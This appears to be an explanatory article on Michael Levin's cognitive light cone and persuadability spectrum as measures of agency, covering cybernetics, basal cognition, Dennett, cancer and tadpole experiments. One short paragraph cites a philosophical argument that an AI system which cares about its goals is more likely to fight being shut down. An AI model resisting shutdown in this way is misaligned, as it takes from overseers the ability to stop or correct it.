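# Cognitive light cones and the persuadability spectrum as measures of agency

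## Goals without brains: the ideas behind the two measures

The cognitive light cone and the persuadability spectrum are two proposed measures of agency, the capacity to act in pursuit of goals. Both come from Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University who studies how groups of cells build and repair bodies. The light cone grades a system by how far its goals reach in space and time. The persuadability spectrum grades it by the kind of intervention that changes its behaviour most efficiently. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (Levin, 2022) places both in a single framework, TAME, which covers animals, single cells, machines and hybrids of living and engineered parts.

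Agents of the same species are fairly easy to compare. A psychologist can rank rats by how fast they learn a maze, but can't use that test to decide whether a white blood cell or a chess program is more of an agent, because neither can run a maze. To compare agents this different, Levin starts from goals, in a sense of the word that engineers worked out in the 1940s and that doesn't refer to brains.

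### Goals in the cybernetic sense

In cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals, a goal is a state that a system works to reach or keep, correcting for disturbances. A household thermostat set to 20°C has a goal in this sense, even if it is not aware of the cold. It measures the room's temperature with a sensor and compares the reading with a stored target value, the set point. If the room is colder than the set point, the thermostat turns the boiler on, then turns it off once the gap closes. If someone opens a window, the boiler runs for longer. The room ends up near 20°C from many different starting temperatures.

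In 1960 the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram described the same cycle as a TOTE loop, short for test, operate, test, exit. In their example, a person hammering a nail checks whether the head sticks up, strikes it, checks again, and stops when it is flush. If *x* is the present state and *s* the set point, the loop acts while the error |*x* − *s*| exceeds some tolerance. Levin (2019), in *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, uses this loop to illustrate homeostasis, the process by which a living thing keeps its internal conditions within limits, and calls homeostasis the "atom" from which larger forms of cognition grow. The set point interests Levin because it describes a state of affairs that may not exist yet. A system with a set point acts on the difference between how things are and how they could be, which Levin sees as the distant ancestor of planning.

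The idea that purpose comes in grades is older than Levin's work. In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow ranked behaviour by how purposive it is. They placed random activity below activity directed at an end, and among directed systems they placed those that correct themselves by feedback above those that do not. Systems that predict, such as a cat that runs to where the mouse is about to be, ranked higher still. Levin adapts this ranking as a continuum of cognitive powers. The ranking orders systems by the type of control they use but does not measure the size of their goals, which the light cone does.

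The cybernetic sense requires little of an agent. *Mind Everywhere* (2026), which Levin wrote with the bioethicist David Resnik, is the most recent full statement of the framework. It defines an agent as a system with the capacity to promote its goals, and says that an agent need be neither conscious nor alive. Viruses, computer programs, corporations and robots can all qualify. So can a thermostat, because it has persistence (it keeps working toward the target despite difficulties) and plasticity (it can get there from different starting points, and the target itself can change). A lump of granite has neither, so the definition excludes it, though many critics think the definition excludes far too little.

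### Basal cognition

If a goal requires only a loop of this kind, systems without brains may have goals too. Basal cognition is a research programme that studies learning, memory and decision-making in cells, tissues and organisms without brains. Pamela Lyon of the University of Adelaide coined the name in 2018, according to Scientific American's *Brains are not required when it comes to thinking and solving problems*. The programme's premise is that complex cognition evolved from simpler forms, so researchers should begin with the simplest organisms that show a given ability and work up, instead of starting with humans and working down (Reid, 2023, *Thoughts from the forest floor*).

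A bacterium swimming toward food compares the nutrient concentration it detects now with what it detected a moment ago, and tends to keep its course while the concentration is rising. Levin treats that time delay as a kind of memory, since it lets the cell respond to a trend and not only to the current level.

The field's favourite organism is the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single cell with millions of nuclei and no nervous system, which can spread over 900 square centimetres. Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues let the slime mould fill a labyrinth with food at two points. The cell withdrew from the dead ends and longer routes until only one tube remained, along the shortest path between the food sources. The same laboratory later laid out food in the pattern of the railway stations around Tokyo, and within about 26 hours the cell had connected them with a network comparable in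 efficiency to the real one.

Reid also explains how the cell does this. Each patch of the slime mould contracts in a rhythm, food speeds up the rhythm nearby, and neighbouring patches synchronise. Tubes that carry a strong flow thicken while those that carry a weak one decay, which leaves the shortest route. Reid adds that the maze experiments test navigation rather than learning, since no one has made the same individual solve the same maze twice. Better evidence of learning comes from Audrey Dussutour of France's National Centre for Scientific Research, who put food at the far end of a bridge coated with caffeine, which slime moulds avoid. The slime moulds held back for days, then crossed, and soon lost their aversion. Scientific American reports that they kept this tolerance through a year of dormancy. In similar experiments with salt, the memory seems to consist of the salt itself, which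 the cell absorbs and stores.

Findings like these show that behaviour can adapt to experience without neurons. Whether they show cognition depends on how broadly the word is defined. Levin defines it very broadly, to cover whatever computations between perception and action let a system respond to more than its immediate present. In *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) propose a more quantitative test, based on how efficiently living systems search among possible solutions to a problem. But anyone who says that the slime mould has the goal of reaching the food still needs to explain what the word "goal" adds to a description of its tubes and the flow through them.

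### The intentional stance

Levin turns to the philosopher Daniel Dennett for that account. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett asked how a person playing chess against a computer might predict its next move. The player could take the physical stance and trace the electrical currents through the machine, which would work in principle but is hopeless in practice. The player could take the design stance and work through the program line by line, assuming that every part works as designed, but the best chess programs had already become too complex for even their own designers to do this. Or the player could take the intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires. In this case, the player would ask what move is best for an opponent that wants checkmate and knows where the pieces are. Dennett considered the choice among stances practical,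 independent of what the system is made of, where it came from or whether it is conscious.

An obvious objection is that the strategy works on everything. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, answered it with the example of the lectern in a lecture hall. If the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there, it should stay put, and it does. The prediction is correct but worthless, because everyone already knew the lectern would stay put. Attributing goals and beliefs is justified only where it gives predictive power that is not available by simpler means.

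A second worry is that agency would then depend on the observer. Dennett imagined Martian physicists who could predict human affairs particle by particle, without appealing to beliefs or desires. If they watched a stockbroker order 500 shares, they would predict every finger movement. But they would miss something real if they failed to see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market. Dennett concluded that people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that whether it succeeds is an objective fact.

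The same paper also treats belief as a matter of degree, with no step at which real belief suddenly begins. Dennett was willing to credit a thermostat with half a dozen beliefs, though he called it about as degenerate a case as one could find. The same mechanism, attached to different equipment, would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so very little ties its internal states to heat in particular. Suppose the thermostat gained eyes that recognised shivering occupants, then some knowledge of geography, then the job of buying its own fuel. Each addition would reduce the number of other things its states could be about, until it became reasonable to say that the device had beliefs about the temperature of this particular room.

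Levin describes the persuadability spectrum as closely related to Dennett's intentional stance, with control added to prediction, so the right description of a system is the one that best allows an experimenter to change what it does. But Levin has moved away from Dennett on objectivity. Levin and Resnik call the detection of agency observer-dependent and "not objective" because it varies with the observer's skill. This view is close to the reading of the intentional stance that Dennett set out to discourage in 1981, and it is a problem for anyone who wants a measurement that different laboratories can repeat.

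Levin and Dennett nonetheless wrote an essay together, *Cognition all the way down*, for the magazine *Aeon* in 2020. In it they urged biologists to treat cells and tissues as "agents with agendas". Biologists, they wrote, accept that people and some animals have goals, but allow such talk about cells only as a teaching aid. Levin and Dennett thought this caution had gone too far and compared it to behaviourism, the school of psychology that for decades refused to explain behaviour by beliefs or expectations. Longer extracts appear in a hostile commentary, Mind Matters' *Are Our Minds Just an Extension of the Minds of Our Cells?* (2020). In them the two argue for a "continuum of how much agency any system has" and reject the idea that humans have real goals and everything else merely "as if" ones. A cell's goals, they say, are roughly the size of a cell, and cells that join into networks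 can pursue larger goals belonging to the whole.

Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, find Dennett's co-authorship surprising. Dennett had justified talk of goals by its usefulness, whereas the essay at times reads as though cells have goals in their own right. Bourrat and Barron separate two questions that the essay conflates: whether a system is even a candidate for having a goal, and whether mentioning a goal makes the explanation shorter or more fruitful. The answers can differ, since a biologist may find it helpful to speak of what a gene is "for" without thinking that the gene has a goal.

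Levin denies that the distinction is sharp. In his view, a system that knows something differs from one that "knows" it in quotation marks only in how useful it is to model the system as having knowledge. He also warns that overlooking cognition where it exists harms research as much as imagining it where it does not. This is fair advice about which hypotheses to test, but it does not answer Bourrat and Barron, because a hypothesis can prove useful in the laboratory without settling what the system itself is like.

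### One definition for every size of system

Levin wants a scale-free measure of agency, one that applies the same definition to systems of any size or material. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, a paper on the light cone framework, argues that most existing accounts of intelligence suit one type of subject, usually a familiar animal at a single "privileged" size and pace of life. Such accounts make it hard to compare even an octopus with a dog, and harder still to compare lab-grown tissues or animals with electronic parts.

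Levin generalises the notion of movement so that it applies to tissues as well as animals. A rat moves through a room, an embryo through a set of possible body shapes, and a cell through possible patterns of gene activity. Each of these is a problem space, the set of states that a system can pass through on the way to a goal. Levin gives the example of tadpoles whose eyes and jaws experimenters had displaced. As the animals matured, the misplaced organs moved along paths not seen in normal tadpoles and stopped once they had formed a largely normal frog face. The face serves as the set point, and it is far bigger than any of the cells building it. Levin uses "Self" for any set of parts that together pursue a goal none of them pursues alone. Selves can be nested, so a cell with its own small goals may also belong to a tissue with larger ones.

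The picture of a cognitive light cone comes from the theory of relativity. Physicists draw time on the vertical axis and squeeze all three dimensions of space onto the horizontal axis. Nothing travels faster than light, so an event at the origin can affect another at distance *x* and later time *t* only if *x* ≤ *ct*, where *c* is the speed of light. The events that meet this condition fill a cone opening upward, and a matching cone below contains the events that could have affected the one at the origin. Levin keeps the axes, puts an organism at the centre, and draws a boundary around the events it can measure and try to influence.

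Levin borrows the light cone from physics loosely. In physics the cone's slope is the same for every observer and the cone never closes, while Levin's boundary has a different shape for each kind of system and ends at the limits of that system's memory, foresight or reach. Levin leaves the deeper parallels with relativity for later exploration.

### Function, experience and the stakes for AI

A high score on either measure is not by itself evidence that a system feels anything, because the ideas behind the measures are not a theory of consciousness. Levin's 2019 argument covers only capacities that an outside observer can test, apart from a few remarks at the end. Levin and Resnik suppose that experience arises somewhere along the spectrum of intelligence, but offer no view of how or why. They reject panpsychism, the doctrine that all matter has some degree of mind.

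In AI safety, it matters whether a system is a tool or an agent. *Desire homuncularism*, a philosophical paper on agency and ethical standing, argues that a system indifferent to its goals should be easier to shut down safely, while one that truly cares about them is more likely to fight for them. Levin offers a scale between tool and agent. Some critics find this scale too liberal because it counts so many systems as agents that the word no longer distinguishes anything. Others hold that only living, self-maintaining things can be agents.

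## The cognitive light cone: grading agents by the size of their goals

Levin counts both a thermostat and a person as agents, so a useful measure has to show how much their agency differs. The light cone compares the largest goals each can pursue. A thermostat's goal covers the current temperature of one room, while a person may work for decades toward something that will happen on another continent.

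### Drawing the diagram

Levin's diagram keeps the axes of relativity, with time running upward, distance running sideways and the system in the centre at "now". In the original version, Levin draws an outline on these axes. Its depth depends on how long the system's memory lasts, its height on how far ahead the system can anticipate, and its width on how far away the system can measure conditions and try to change them. Anything outside the outline is "mentally inaccessible" to the system.

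A tick has a tiny cognitive light cone. It senses and acts on what is right next to it, remembers little and anticipates almost nothing. A dog's cone reaches much further into the past than into the future, because dogs have good memories but plan very little. Levin doubts that anyone could get a dog to care about what will happen several miles away, or in two weeks. Humans can remember back roughly 100 years and look decades ahead, and some try to influence events across the whole planet or beyond.

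The human cognitive light cone is unusual in extending past the person's own death. A fish can succeed at the goal of surviving because it looks only a short way ahead and will usually live that long. People can see that they must eventually fail at the same goal, and Levin suggests that this is why they may put other goals ahead of survival.

On this account, the outline grows as organisms become able to connect events that are far apart. A very simple organism can only prefer one state of its immediate surroundings to another. An animal that learns by association can pursue a sound or smell that has no benefit in itself but has been followed by food in the past. Levin also ties the outline's size to the difference between choosing to act and merely being pushed. The more an action depends on events that are distant, long past or still to come, the more useful it is for an observer to treat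 it as a choice.

The figures for the tick, the dog and the human are illustrations, not based on experiments. The same paper gives the dog's limit as two weeks in one place and a month in another. Levin called for behavioural data to fill in the diagrams, but it is unclear whether anyone can put reliable numbers on the cone.

The cognitive light cone also differs in shape from the light cone in physics, which widens with distance from the present. Levin's 2022 diagram is widest at the present and tapers toward the past and future, as memory and prediction become less reliable.

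### From reach to goals

Levin's definition of the cognitive light cone has changed more than his drawing of it. In 2019 he described the boundary as enclosing the events that a system can "measure, model, and try to affect", and based its size partly on the system's senses and effectors, the parts it acts with. By 2022 he had redefined the boundary in terms of goals. It now encloses the largest states of affairs that a system can represent and work toward, and Levin says explicitly that it does not show how far the system can sense or act.

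A system can have a small goal even if it senses or acts over a long distance. A large telescope gathers light from galaxies billions of light years away, but its control system works only to keep the mirror pointed at one patch of sky. A bigger mirror would let the telescope detect more without enlarging its goal. The 2019 wording might still exclude the galaxies, since no telescope tries to affect them, but it works less well for a thermostat in London that measures the temperature of a room in Sydney and switches a boiler there on and off. The thermostat senses and acts across some 17,000 kilometres, but its goal is only to keep that one room warm.

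For a person worried about the death of the sun, the mismatch is reversed. The sun has roughly five billion years left, and its death is currently far beyond anyone's reach. Yet in 2019 Levin already used people troubled by the fate of our star as an example of very complex Selves, and added that some of them are working toward long-distance space travel. The example fits the later definition better than the one it originally accompanied, which suggests that Levin had the size of goals in mind from the beginning. The remark about space travel also fits the later definition, which requires a system to work toward its goal, so worry that never leads to action would not enlarge the cone.

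Levin has not completely separated the two ideas. The 2022 paper still lists longer memory, and managing sensing and action over larger spaces, among the general traits of larger Selves. This is reasonable as a generalisation, since a system that cannot detect a distant state will seldom be able to correct it. But it would be a mistake to measure the range of a system's senses and report the result as the size of its goals. From here on, including in the objections and tests, "light cone" means the 2022 version, which is the size of the largest goal that a system can represent and work toward.

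In the latest restatement, *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) still use the cone to represent the size of a system's goals, but they treat the two-axis drawing as an approximation of something with many dimensions. Besides how far the goals extend in space and time, these dimensions include the complexity of the goals, the variety of means for reaching them, the structure of the problem spaces, and the range of other beings whose fate the system takes into account.

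Some comparisons remain easy because one agent's goals are larger in every dimension. A bacterium tracks the concentration of sugar around it, whereas a person can store sugar for a cake or work to stabilise world food prices over the coming century. But Pezzulo and Levin point out that goals that are large in one dimension need not be large in another. A honey bee can navigate to goals over a fairly large area, although its goals do not extend far in time.

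This limits which systems the cone can rank. Suppose two systems have scores (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) and (*b*₁, …, *b*ₙ), with one score per dimension. The first has the larger cone if *a*ᵢ ≥ *b*ᵢ on every dimension and it is strictly ahead on at least one. If the bee leads in space and some other animal leads in time, neither cone is larger until someone decides how to weigh metres against minutes, and the definition gives no rule for doing so. The cone therefore gives each agent a profile of scores rather than a single number. Levin can accept this result, since he has always denied that agents form a single ranking.

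The longer list also includes the variety of means a system has for reaching its goals, which is separate from the size of those goals. Pezzulo and Levin take their definition of intelligence from a saying attributed to the psychologist William James, that intelligence means a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it. By this definition, the variety of means is a measure of intelligence, and a system can have many means while pursuing very small goals. For example, a chess program has countless routes to checkmate but no goal beyond the board.

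### Selves inside Selves

Levin assigns separate cones to a swarm, each animal in it, and the organs, cells and molecular networks inside each animal. These Selves are partly made of the same matter, and their goals can conflict. An experimenter can also influence them separately, because what rewards an animal may not reward its liver cells.

Levin counts a group of parts as a Self if it has goals, memories, and a capacity to respond to reward and punishment, all on a larger scale than any part could manage alone. When a rat learns to press a lever for food, the cells in its paw touch the lever and the cells in its gut receive the sugar. No single cell is involved in both events, so the association between them belongs to the rat as a whole.

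In an early embryo, cells on each side of the midline normally switch on genes specific to that side, which later determine where the heart and other organs go. Experimenters can disturb this process so that the outcome becomes random, but Levin reports that all the cells in a region still switch on the same set of genes. If each cell's outcome were independent, the pattern would be speckled.

Gap junctions, channels that connect the inside of one cell to the inside of the next, are part of the explanation. Through them, a cell deep in a tissue receives filtered information about conditions at the edge. Levin argues that this sharing allows the group to hold a set point that no individual cell could detect, such as the length of a limb. An axolotl, a type of salamander, can regrow exactly the missing part of a leg, wherever it is cut, and then stop. Cells that share too little never form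 a larger Self, but if they share too much, they all end up in the same state and the tissue loses its division of labour.

A larger Self can change its parts' surroundings so that they serve its goal while pursuing their own smaller goals. The parts don't need to understand the larger goal. Levin applies this even to one person at different times of day. Someone who wants to lose weight might lock the refrigerator in the evening and put the keys somewhere inconvenient, because the same person at midnight will have a shorter cone and prefer food now to health later.

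Because one body contains many cones, anyone describing an animal's cone has to specify which Self they mean. A cone can also change within a lifetime, and Levin's account of cancer depends on this.

### Stress as a sign of goals

To draw a cone, an observer has to identify the system's goals. Levin proposes looking at what causes it stress. By stress he means the whole system's response to the gap between its present state and its set point. In the notation used earlier for the thermostat, stress rises with |*x* − *s*|. A shortage of glucose can stress a single cell, a limb that is too short can stress a regenerating body, and a rival on its territory can stress an animal. Some people feel stress about inequality on the other side of the world. The largest state of affairs that can stress a system marks the edge of its cone.

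Levin also proposes that stress helps build larger Selves. In his hypothesis, a cell far from its set point sends out stress signals that spread to its neighbours. Because the neighbours use the same molecules for their own stress, they react as they would to their own. If an organ begins to form in the wrong place, the signal could make surrounding cells move aside more readily until the organ reaches its proper position and the signal fades. Damage to one organ can likewise lead other cells to grow or take over its function.

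Defining stress as distance from a goal risks circularity, because an observer can't use stress to discover the goal unless the stress can be detected independently. In practice, an observer can disturb the system and see whether it spends energy undoing the disturbance. For example, an experimenter can shorten a salamander's limb and watch it regrow. The method works worst for the largest cones, because no one can run such a test on a goal about the state of the planet in 2100.

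### Cancer as a shrinking cone

In biology, Levin applies the light cone mainly to cancer. Healthy cells cooperate to maintain organs far larger than themselves. Levin argues that a cancer cell has lost contact with the signals that tie it to the rest of the tissue, and its goals have shrunk to the scale of a single cell. The rest of the body then becomes part of its environment. The cell behaves much as its single-celled ancestors did, dividing as often as it can and moving wherever nutrients are plentiful.

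The cone shrinks in space, from a whole body to the surface of one cell, and Levin says it also shrinks in time. Normal tissues make repairs that keep a human body alive for up to about 100 years, while a tumour may kill its host, and therefore itself, within a year. Levin thinks a cancer cell is no more selfish than a healthy one, because both work for a Self and the cancer cell's Self has only become smaller. Intermediate cases include teratomas, which are tumours that contain organised teeth, hair or muscle but do not form a working embryo.

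This account's claim about space is stronger than its figures for time, since the limb that a group of cells restores really is much larger than any of them. A tumour that kills in a year has an effect a year away, which is different from having a goal a year away. Pezzulo and Levin give individual cells only minutes of memory and anticipation, and a cancer cell presumably has no more. The 100-year figure has a similar problem. A thermostat that keeps a room at 20°C for fifty years does not have a fifty-year goal, because at each moment it only corrects the present error. Lifelong repair of a body could work in the same way.

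If isolation can cause cancer, disrupting communication among genetically normal cells should produce cancerous behaviour, and restoring communication should suppress it even in cells with cancer-causing mutations. Levin cites earlier experiments in which plastic barriers placed between cells induced tumours, while powder made from the same plastic did not. If he is right, some treatments could aim to reconnect cancer cells to their neighbours instead of killing them.

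### The tadpole experiments

Levin's laboratory has tested the prediction on tadpoles of the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*, mostly by changing cells' voltage. The inside of a cell is normally negative relative to the outside. Depolarising a cell reduces this difference, and hyperpolarising it makes the inside more negative. Cancer cells are often depolarised compared with healthy ones. The review *Cancer: A bioelectric disease?* describes this depolarisation as a result of cancer-causing signals and, in some settings, as one of the causes of malignant behaviour.

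In *Discovering novel phenotypes with automatically inferred dynamic models*, Lobo, Lobikin and Levin (2017) exposed frog embryos to ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug that opens chloride channels in what they call instructor cells and so depolarises them. In 97% of 313 treated animals, the pigment cells behaved like melanoma: they multiplied, grew long branches, and invaded organs and blood vessels, while 99% of 258 controls remained normal. Each animal converted either completely or not at all. The pigment cells changed even when they were far from the depolarised cells, and the treatment involved no carcinogen or cancer-causing mutation.

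An independent group has reproduced the effect on pigment but disputes its cause. Catrupay-Valdebenito, Burgos and colleagues (2026), in *Ivermectin exposition during neurulation induces neural tube defects and neuromuscular alterations*, gave embryos ivermectin only while the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, was forming. At the higher of the two doses they examined closely, the number of pigment cells in a region between the eyes rose from about 68 to 118, and some appeared in abnormal places. They think the drug probably acts through P2X4, a channel that admits calcium, rather than through the glycine-gated chloride channel that Levin's group proposed. They saw no effect at 100 nanomolar, although the chloride channel begins to respond at about 30.

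This argument is suggestive but not decisive. The pigment effect reached half its maximum at about 513 nanomolar, fairly close to the 390 nanomolar that Catrupay-Valdebenito and colleagues cite for the chloride channel. They also found that blocking glycine receptors left pigmentation normal, but ivermectin opens those receptors, so blocking them alone doesn't show whether ivermectin acts through them. A better test would combine the blocker with ivermectin. *Universal multilayer network embedding reveals a causal link* reports the same invasive pigment cells in tadpoles exposed to muscimol, which activates another family of chloride channels, those that respond to the neurotransmitter GABA. The pigment effect therefore looks solid, but how ivermectin produces it is unresolved.

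The opposite manipulation, hyperpolarising cells, has weaker effects. Chernet and Levin (2014), in *Transmembrane voltage potential of somatic cells controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis at long-range*, injected frog embryos at the 16-cell stage with genetic instructions for an oncogene, a gene that promotes cancer. Up to half of embryos treated this way develop growths that resemble tumours in their rapid cell division, low oxygen and disorganised tissue. In some embryos, they also injected a different cell with instructions for a channel that hyperpolarises cells. Fewer of these embryos developed growths, even though the oncogene's protein was still present and the hyperpolarised cells could be at the opposite end of the body.

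Chernet, Adams and colleagues later used light to switch on hyperpolarising proteins in the cells that carried the oncogene (*Use of genetically encoded, light-gated ion translocators to control tumorigenesis*, 2016). The table gives both sets of results.

| Oncogene | Method of hyperpolarising cells | Fewer embryos with growths | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gli1* | Potassium channel in distant cells | 29% | Chernet and Levin |
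| *Xrel3* | Potassium channel in distant cells | 35% or 39% (the paper gives both) | Chernet and Levin |
| *KRAS* | Extra chloride in the water | 32% to 38% | Chernet and Levin |
| *KRAS* | Extra chloride, plus added chloride channels in distant cells | 44% | Chernet and Levin |
| *KRAS* | Light-driven proton pump in the oncogene-bearing cells | 32% | Chernet and colleagues |
| *KRAS* | Light-gated channel in the oncogene-bearing cells | 31% | Chernet and colleagues |

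These reductions are relative, so if 50 embryos in 100 would have developed growths without treatment, a reduction of a third still leaves about 33 with them. Chernet and Levin say they had to keep the doses low to avoid disturbing normal development. Hyperpolarisation could also reverse existing growths. When Chernet and colleagues delayed the light until growths had formed, 31% more embryos returned to normal than in the group without light. Three drugs developed against human cancers made no difference.

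### Shrinking goals or changed signals?

The experiments show that voltage can influence cancer-like behaviour, sometimes from far away, but not that any cell's goals have changed size. The mechanisms that the researchers propose do not involve goals.

Lobo and colleagues explained the ivermectin results with a model of 14 equations that describe how serotonin, its receptors and other molecules raise or lower one another's levels. A machine-learning method had fitted the model to 20 earlier experiments. They then simulated 576 combinations of treatments, looking for one that would produce a tadpole in which only some of the pigment cells had converted, which had never been seen before. Only one combination, of three reagents, stood out. When they tried it on 167 real embryos, 22% showed partial conversion and 54% converted fully. The model had predicted 75% partial conversion and no full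 conversion, so its proportions were wrong, but it led them to an outcome that years of laboratory work had missed. Its variables are concentrations of molecules and drugs, along with one overall level of conversion for each tadpole.

That single level is also the model's main gap, because treating the whole tadpole as one unit doesn't explain how pigment cells all over the body come to behave alike. Levin could say that a larger Self is making the decision, and in a 2019 paper he did describe the pigment cells as one coherent deciding unit. But in the same paper he presents their conversion as confirming that cancer begins when cells drop out of the larger Self. If each pigment cell had shrunk to goals of its own, we might expect the cells to convert independently. Instead they respond together to a signal from distant cells, which looks more like a collective following a bad instruction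 than a collective breaking up.

The mechanism proposed for suppressing tumours has even less to do with Selves. Chernet and Levin suggest that hyperpolarised cells drive away bacteria that produce butyrate, a small fatty acid. The bacteria gather instead near the cells that carry the oncogene, where butyrate slows cell division. Two of three antibiotic treatments fitted this idea, raising the number of embryos with growths by 26% and 32%. The explanation remains tentative because the researchers could not track butyrate inside a living tadpole. If it is correct, bacteria carry part of the signal. The light experiments are no better as evidence of reconnection, because they changed the voltage of the oncogene-bearing cells directly and did not test whether those cells had resumed communication with their neighbours.

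Explaining the tadpole results therefore requires signalling between cells, but not the light cone. Levin judges a metaphor by whether it improves prediction and control. By that standard, the cone gets some credit for directing attention to communication across whole tissues when most cancer research concentrated on damage within individual cells, though the best new prediction came from the signalling model.

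An experiment that tested the cone itself would have to check whether the cells pursue a goal. Researchers could restore communication to cancerous cells in a limb that can regenerate, wait for the tumour to regress, and then remove part of the limb. If the formerly cancerous cells helped to rebuild the limb to the right size and then stopped, they would have regained a goal as large as a limb. If they only stopped dividing too fast, a change in signals would be enough to explain the result.

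## The persuadability spectrum: grading agents by what changes their behaviour

A researcher could change what a cancer cell does by reconnecting it to its neighbours, editing its genes or altering its voltage. If the cell can learn, the researcher could also try to train it. Levin places a system on the persuadability spectrum according to which conceptual and practical tools work best for rationally modifying its behaviour.

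The idea grew out of regenerative medicine. In a November 2025 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Michael Levin*, Levin described three possible approaches to getting a patient's cells to regrow a lost limb. One could manage every molecular event, manage the signals that direct stem cells, or give the cells a single high-level prompt to build a limb and leave the details to them. Levin expects most molecular biologists to find the third option crazy, and says that only experiments can show whether it is.

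### From clocks to people

Levin illustrates the spectrum with a clock, a thermostat, a dog and a group of people arguing. Many other kinds of system fall between these examples.

A mechanical clock is at the far left of the spectrum. Nobody can reward it, punish it or talk it into running faster. The only way to change its behaviour is to open it and alter the parts, which Levin calls rewiring. This requires detailed knowledge of the parts, and the clock contributes nothing to the change. Turning the hands doesn't give it a new goal, because it has no stored target and runs on from wherever the hands now point.

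A thermostat stores a target temperature, its set point. Someone who wants a warmer room needs to know how to read and change the set point, but not how the boiler works, because the thermostat does the measuring, comparing and switching by itself. Levin treats this kind of control as the best evidence that a system has a goal. If an experimenter can find where the target is stored, rewrite it, and then watch the system pursue the new one, describing the system in terms of goals is justified.

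A trainer changes a dog's behaviour with rewards and punishments, which requires some knowledge of what the dog likes, dislikes and can perceive. The dog's own nervous system connects the reward to the action that earned it and changes the dog's future behaviour. As Levin points out, people trained dogs and horses for thousands of years without knowing any neuroscience.

Human beings stand at the far right of the spectrum because reasons can change what they do. For Levin, this means that the listener understands an argument and is moved by it, rather than just responding to a signal. A dog that runs to the kitchen at the word "dinner" is responding to a signal, while a person who gives up smoking after reading about lung cancer has followed an argument and may go on to change other habits that the writer never mentioned. The writer doesn't need to know anything about the reader's synapses,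 because the reader's brain makes the necessary chemical changes.

Levin adds that this openness makes thinkers vulnerable, since a sceptical or existential argument can leave them depressed even though the words carry almost no energy. But people can also use it to change their own patterns of thought through long practice, which he describes as a long-term version of free will.

In the interview, Levin said that from left to right on the spectrum, systems become easier to reprogram, influencing them takes less effort, and the intervener needs to know less about their mechanism. Other kinds of knowledge become more important, though. Changing a friend's mind, unlike repairing a clock, requires a shared language and some idea of what the friend already believes.

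Systems further to the right also respond to the tools that work on systems to their left. A surgeon can replace a person's hip, aspirin can lower the temperature set point that a fever has raised, an employer can offer a bonus, and a friend can give advice. A system's position therefore depends on which tool works best. Levin denies that the order is a ladder of evolutionary progress, because evolution can move a lineage in any direction. He also doesn't reserve the right-hand side for living things, and he thinks modern machines are moving toward it.

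### The ratio of results to effort

To place a system, Levin compares what each way of dealing with it yields with what it costs. For a tool *t*, the comparison is

*R*(*t*) = (prediction and control gained by using *t*) ÷ (effort and knowledge put into using *t*)

and the system belongs at the point on the spectrum whose tools give the highest *R*. Levin states this ratio in words and gives no units for any of its terms. A laboratory therefore can't calculate *R* for a tissue and publish a figure for others to check. But the ratio can still rank two tools if the gap between them is large enough.

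Levin gives the example of getting a pigeon to tell videos of dance from videos of martial arts. An experimenter working from the bottom up would have to read the visual input from individual neurons in the bird's brain, work out which kind of video was playing, and stimulate other neurons to make the bird walk to a button and press it. Levin thinks this may be possible one day, though "not in our lifetimes".

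The alternative is to train the pigeon, which researchers have already done. The trainer needs videos, a button and a reward, and has to know which videos show dancing. The pigeon works out how to tell a dance step from a kick, so the trainer doesn't have to know how the bird sees or even be able to say what the difference is.

Both methods aim to get the pigeon to press the button for the right videos, so the numerator of the ratio would be the same if both succeeded. The comparison then depends on effort, and training takes so much less that the missing units don't matter. With present technology, neural control does even worse, because it doesn't produce the result at all.

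The ratio seems safest to use when the result is fixed in advance, as in this example. Otherwise an action that takes almost no effort could have the best ratio while achieving very little. Thumping an old television takes no knowledge and sometimes clears the picture, so it might have a better ratio than a proper repair, but few people would conclude that it is the best way to understand televisions.

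Deciding which effort to count is harder. Animal trainers draw on a long history of trial and error, and anyone who argues with another person has spent years learning a language. If this earlier work counts, the tools on the right of the spectrum seem to save less effort. If it doesn't count because people have already done it, a system's position depends partly on what its observers know.

Levin and Resnik still used the ratio in 2026, calling it a reliable indicator of whether researchers have found the best level at which to interact with a complex system. They prefer it as an early sign of success because the alternative, fecundity (the power of a way of thinking to generate discoveries), becomes clear only over decades. In one of their examples, a 24-hour treatment set off a year and a half of leg regrowth in a vertebrate, during which nobody directed the individual cells.

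This is an impressive return, but the figures measure only time. They leave out the research needed to find the treatment, and there is no estimate of the effort that the alternative, controlling a myriad of cells or genes directly, would take. Levin and Resnik also accept that the best approach to a tissue may combine genetic rewiring with tools such as training. The tissue would then cover a range of the spectrum, and the ratio would have to compare mixtures of tools.

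### Too far right, too far left

Crediting a thermostat with hopes places it too far to the right on the spectrum. The description adds nothing to what the set point already predicts, and trying to persuade the thermostat won't warm the room. The opposite mistake is to insist on controlling a pigeon neuron by neuron, which places it too far to the left and means taking on an enormous job that the bird could do for itself.

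Levin uses a thermos flask to show that his approach can count against mental descriptions as well as for them. A thermos keeps hot drinks hot and cold drinks cold because the vacuum between its walls slows the flow of heat in both directions. Anyone who understands this can estimate how fast coffee will cool, and can build a better flask by improving the vacuum. Supposing that the thermos knows whether to keep a drink hot or cold helps with neither task. Unlike a thermostat, the thermos also has no target temperature, so lukewarm coffee poured into it slowly goes cold.

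Levin contrasts the thermos with a living mouse at the top of a hill, whose movements Newton's laws alone can't predict. Tufts University's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a page where Levin answers questions about his laboratory's work, compares the mouse with a bowling ball on the same hill. An observer can predict the ball's movements by studying the slope, but predicting the mouse's movements requires knowing what it perceives and believes about the slope. For example, the mouse might stay where it is because of a cat that left an hour ago.

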